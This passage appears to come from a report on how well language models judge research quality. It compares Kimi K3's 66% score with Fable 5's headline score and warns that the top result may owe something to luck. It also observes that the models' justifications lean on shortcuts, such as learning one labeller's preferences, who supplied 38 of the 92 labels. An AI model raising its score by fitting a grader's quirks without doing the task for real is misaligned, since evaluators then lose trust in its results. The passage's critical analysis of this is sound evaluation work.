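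Kimi K3 scored 66% with both the rubric and examples, which is higher than Fable 5's headline score. But this was the best of 20 results in the table, so luck probably contributed. The examples may also have raised scores without making the models better at recognising good research. In their written justifications, models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could raise its score by learning that person's preferences.
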